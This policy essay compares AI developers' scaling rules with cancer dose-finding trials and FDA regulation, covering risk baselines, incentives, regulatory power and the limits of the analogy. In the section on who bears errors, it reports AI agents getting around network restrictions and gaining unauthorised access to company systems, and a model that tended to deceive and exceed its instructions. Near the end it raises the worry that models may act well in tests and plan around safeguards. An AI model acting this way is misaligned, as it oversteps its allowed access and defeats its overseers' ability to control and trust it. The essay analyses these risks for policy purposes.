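Suppose a company releases any model that adds no more than 25% to the risk from models already available. Each release adds 20%, and rivals then catch up, so the new risk level becomes the baseline for the next release. After ten releases the risk is 6.2 times what it was, and the company has never broken its rule. If the company instead adds 10% per release and releases twice as often, the risk after twenty releases is 6.7 times the original. Smaller steps don't help, because the rule compares each model only with the last one.

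A fixed limit of twice the original risk would change the result. The company would stop after three releases with 20% steps, at 1.7 times the original risk, and after seven with 10% steps, at 1.9 times. The step size would then affect only how close the company gets to the limit.

Project Optimus also shifted dose-finding from how high a dose can go to which dose is best. Scaling rules only limit how far a developer may go. The AI Now Institute argues that regulators should judge AI systems on effectiveness as well as safety, and that good evidence of specific benefits is missing. An AI counterpart to Project Optimus would assess whether a larger model's additional benefits justify its additional risks.

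But developers use proxies because they can't measure the risk itself. The FDA could ask companies to compare doses on tumour shrinkage and side effects because doctors can see both within months. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that for AI in work such as emergency response, society has never agreed on an acceptable failure rate, and there is no accident record to derive one from. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can list all the harms, let alone attach probabilities to them. Anterola and colleagues have tried to base thresholds for cyber and biological misuse on expected harm. For automated AI research, they abandoned this approach and used the observed rate of AI progress instead.

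Step size also matters a great deal if a dangerous ability appears suddenly, because the right target doesn't help a developer whose model goes from harmless to catastrophic between two tests. Over many steps the target probably matters more, but one very large step may cause a catastrophe that prevents the company from taking any more.

### Who bears the errors

Phase I teams saw side effects within weeks but almost never learned when they had chosen the wrong dose. Only the few companies that paid for late failures, such as AstraZeneca, changed their designs.

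AI developers build, test and sell the same models, so some of their mistakes do affect them. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests only after OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look. It found three cases it had missed, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

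A developer feels the costs of caution much sooner. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, says Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. A company with commitments that large notices every month of delay. The harm from too little testing may fall on strangers, who the AI Now Institute points out would struggle to prove which company's system caused it.

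Phase I investigators and AI developers have opposite incentives. An investigator sees her own patients get hurt if she raises the dose too fast, but notices nothing wrong if she stops too low. As we would expect, the 3+3 rule tends to stop too low. By the same reasoning, we would expect scaling rules to gradually let developers go further. Anthropic did replace fixed steps with judgement, but the reasons it gave could also explain the change, so this is only weak support.

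Feedback on errors that show up as incidents is far quicker in AI than it was in oncology, where drug labels took between three and 24 years to change. An article in Sky News Arabia on whether an "FDA" for AI is workable reports that OpenAI postponed a new model in 2026 after tests showed it tended to deceive and to exceed its instructions. But if a model gave a stranger useful advice about a weapon, there might be no record that anyone connects with the model.

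An analyst quoted in the same article wants to make developers bear the consequences of their errors by requiring them to buy insurance from independent firms, which would assess how safe the models are. This might work for ordinary damage. Common Dreams objects that insurance and liability assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody can pay for a catastrophe that kills a large share of the people who would be owed compensation.

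### Guidance and the power to refuse

For years regulators recommended considering alternatives to the 3+3 rule, and very little changed. But dose-optimization plans spread through one large research network after the FDA asked for them and warned that it could put trials on hold.

Carpenter and Ezell partly explain the difference in their account of the FDA, where they argue that a regulator's ability to write testing rules depends heavily on its control over what happens after testing. Drug companies also need approval for future products, so even a profitable one has reason to stay on good terms with the agency. Most AI companies face no comparable approval requirement, and the AI Now Institute says fines are often just a budgeted expense for them. *An FDA for AI?*, a Tech Policy Press interview about the Ada Lovelace Institute paper *Safe before sale* (2023), adds that requiring approval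 puts the burden of proof on the developer and lets the regulator build expertise.

The cancer case supports this lesson less neatly than it seems to, because the FDA had its veto all along. Since 1962 it has required proof that drugs work, yet for decades it accepted the maximum tolerated dose. To change that, officials had to decide what they wanted and be willing to refuse approval. The FDA's power also shrinks once a drug is on sale, as the sotorasib case showed. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 postmarketing commitments five years later.

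In 2026 the United States tried something close to the reverse, using a power to refuse without a published standard. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the White House set up a supposedly voluntary process for evaluating frontier models. When Anthropic widened access to its Claude Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the US. Anthropic found the ban too complicated to enforce and shut the models down for weeks. Cato complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It also opposes FDA-style approval, but says the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. The government changed what Anthropic did, but other developers could learn little about what to do differently.

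The other common objection is speed. The analyst in Sky News Arabia says a drug takes ten years to reach patients, while a model is out of date in six months. Those ten years cover a drug's entire development, but deciding whether to raise the dose takes a few weeks for each group of patients, close to the month Anthropic allowed itself in 2024 for a full assessment.

AI may also need regulatory checks at a different stage. A failed drug does no harm on the shelf, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone could steal a model its developer never released. OpenAI's agents did their damage during internal tests. For AI, the more useful part of the FDA's system may be the clinical hold, which can stop work long before a company has anything to sell.

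Congress has a bill that goes part of the way. The only detailed account used here is *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from Amuse on X, a partisan newsletter that wants the bill changed. It says the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make some developers hire outside verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifiers would judge whether a developer's own safety framework is good enough, including for models it uses internally. The rule would cover only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Verifiers would have a reason to please the developers that hire them, although the bill has rules on conflicts of interest. The FDA has a milder version of this problem, since company fees pay for much of its work (65%, by one 2022 estimate that the AI Now Institute cites).

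None of this is likely to come quickly. Carpenter and Ezell note that under a 1906 law the US government could only remove bad drugs from the market, and that it did not review drugs before sale until the 1930s.

### Whether a rule should be hard to change

Companies rewrote their scaling rules within three years, while the 3+3 rule hardly changed for decades. This is evidence against the idea that hidden errors keep a rule in place, because errors in scaling rules would also be hidden, since nobody has yet seen the catastrophes these rules guard against.

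The difference is probably that nobody controlled the 3+3 rule. No investigator could change it for the whole profession, and anyone who wanted to use another design in a single trial had to convince a funder, an ethics committee and a regulator. A scaling rule is controlled by the company it is supposed to restrain. Some developers announced that they would keep rewriting their rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that expected to change its framework as it observed how its models behaved in use.

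So resistance to change is partly a merit. A rule that a company can rewrite in a month won't hold it back when stopping becomes expensive. A stable rule also lets outsiders study it. The 3+3 rule stayed much the same from trial to trial, so reviewers could count the trials that used it over thirty years, and statisticians could work out how often it went wrong. Nobody will be able to do that for a scaling rule that lasts for two or three models.

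But the harm in oncology was considerable, because companies kept choosing the highest tolerated dose long after the 1994 guideline questioned it. AI changes faster than cancer drugs do, so a bad AI rule from 2023 could do more damage by 2033. Carpenter and Ezell recommend treating the rules in force at any time as partly an experiment. *Trust but Verify* describes a similar approach in California, where companies design their own practices while the state checks their claims and collects evidence for later laws.

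Cancer trials offer a compromise that AI developers could copy. A team defines its DLTs before the first patient enrols. It must go back to the ethics committee to change the definition midway, but it can choose a new one for its next trial. A developer could likewise fix its thresholds and tests when a training run starts, and apply any new ones only to the next run. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have replaced its autonomy tests partway through without someone else's agreement. The rule would have to define a run, which is difficult because developers keep modifying a model after the main training ends. Carpenter and Ezell raise the same difficulty in deciding when a modified model counts as a new product.

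### Where the comparison fails

Oncologists published roughly 250 dose-finding trials a year between 2008 and 2014. A handful of companies train frontier models, and each makes only a few of the largest runs a year. Suppose one scaling rule lets a developer pass a dangerous level untested in 2% of runs, and a better rule in 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 runs under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the industry made 30 such runs a year, completing the runs for both rules would take about 150 years.

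Statisticians made up for the shortage of real evidence by simulating trials. They could do this because they know roughly what a dose-toxicity curve looks like, but nobody has a comparable curve for dangerous AI abilities. An AI developer can run an automated test thousands of times on one model, while a phase I team has only three to six patients at a dose, so the developer's uncertainty is mostly about whether the test measures the danger.

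Tests that involve people have not become cheaper. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a blog post by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, considers how a company could show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded groups could get a dangerous ability out of a model. The company would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At $1 million each, the attempts would cost $3 billion. By the same calculation, three patients without a DLT rule out only a true DLT rate above 63%.

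AI also has no agreed equivalent of a DLT. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says there is no "common measuring stick" for when a model becomes dangerous. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that without an accepted level of risk, developers can claim to be safe by standards nobody can verify. Definitions of a DLT vary between trials too, but oncologists agree that liver failure is a harm and can tell when a patient has it.

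More fundamentally, the 3+3 rule depends on some patients being harmed. Dose-limiting toxicities are common enough to count, and patients usually recover from them, so investigators can learn from each one and continue the trial. A scaling rule can't work that way if the harm is a catastrophe. The developer has to stop at a warning sign instead, and no one has observed how often that sign leads to the harm.

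Some harms from AI won't show up during testing, just as many drug side effects appear after the first cycle of treatment. A drug doesn't behave better because it is in a trial, but Carpenter and Ezell mention the concern that training could teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a UN panel's warning that AI systems may come to understand safeguards and plan around them. The physician's blog post adds that drug trials are designed to find harm to the person taking the drug, not to find out whether somebody could use it against other people.

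Drug companies also pay for their own trials and choose their own doses, so both fields involve self-interest. In a cancer trial, though, hospital doctors treat the patients and the FDA sees the results. A regulator might not know that an AI model exists, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, or might see only some of the tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that outside evaluators can usually warn a laboratory but can't stop it. They want someone whose pay doesn't depend on the project going ahead to challenge each important decision in writing before it is made.

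The blog post lists ethics committees and independent safety monitoring boards as standard for drugs and "not a standard" for AI. Copying them would not be simple, because a hospital's ethics committee checks that patients understand the risks and have agreed to take them, and most of the people an AI system could harm have not agreed to any risk. An ethics board for a training run would have to judge what risks a company may impose on people who will never hear of the run. The committee's more routine work would transfer easily: it makes the team write down, before starting, when it will stop, and it has to approve any change.
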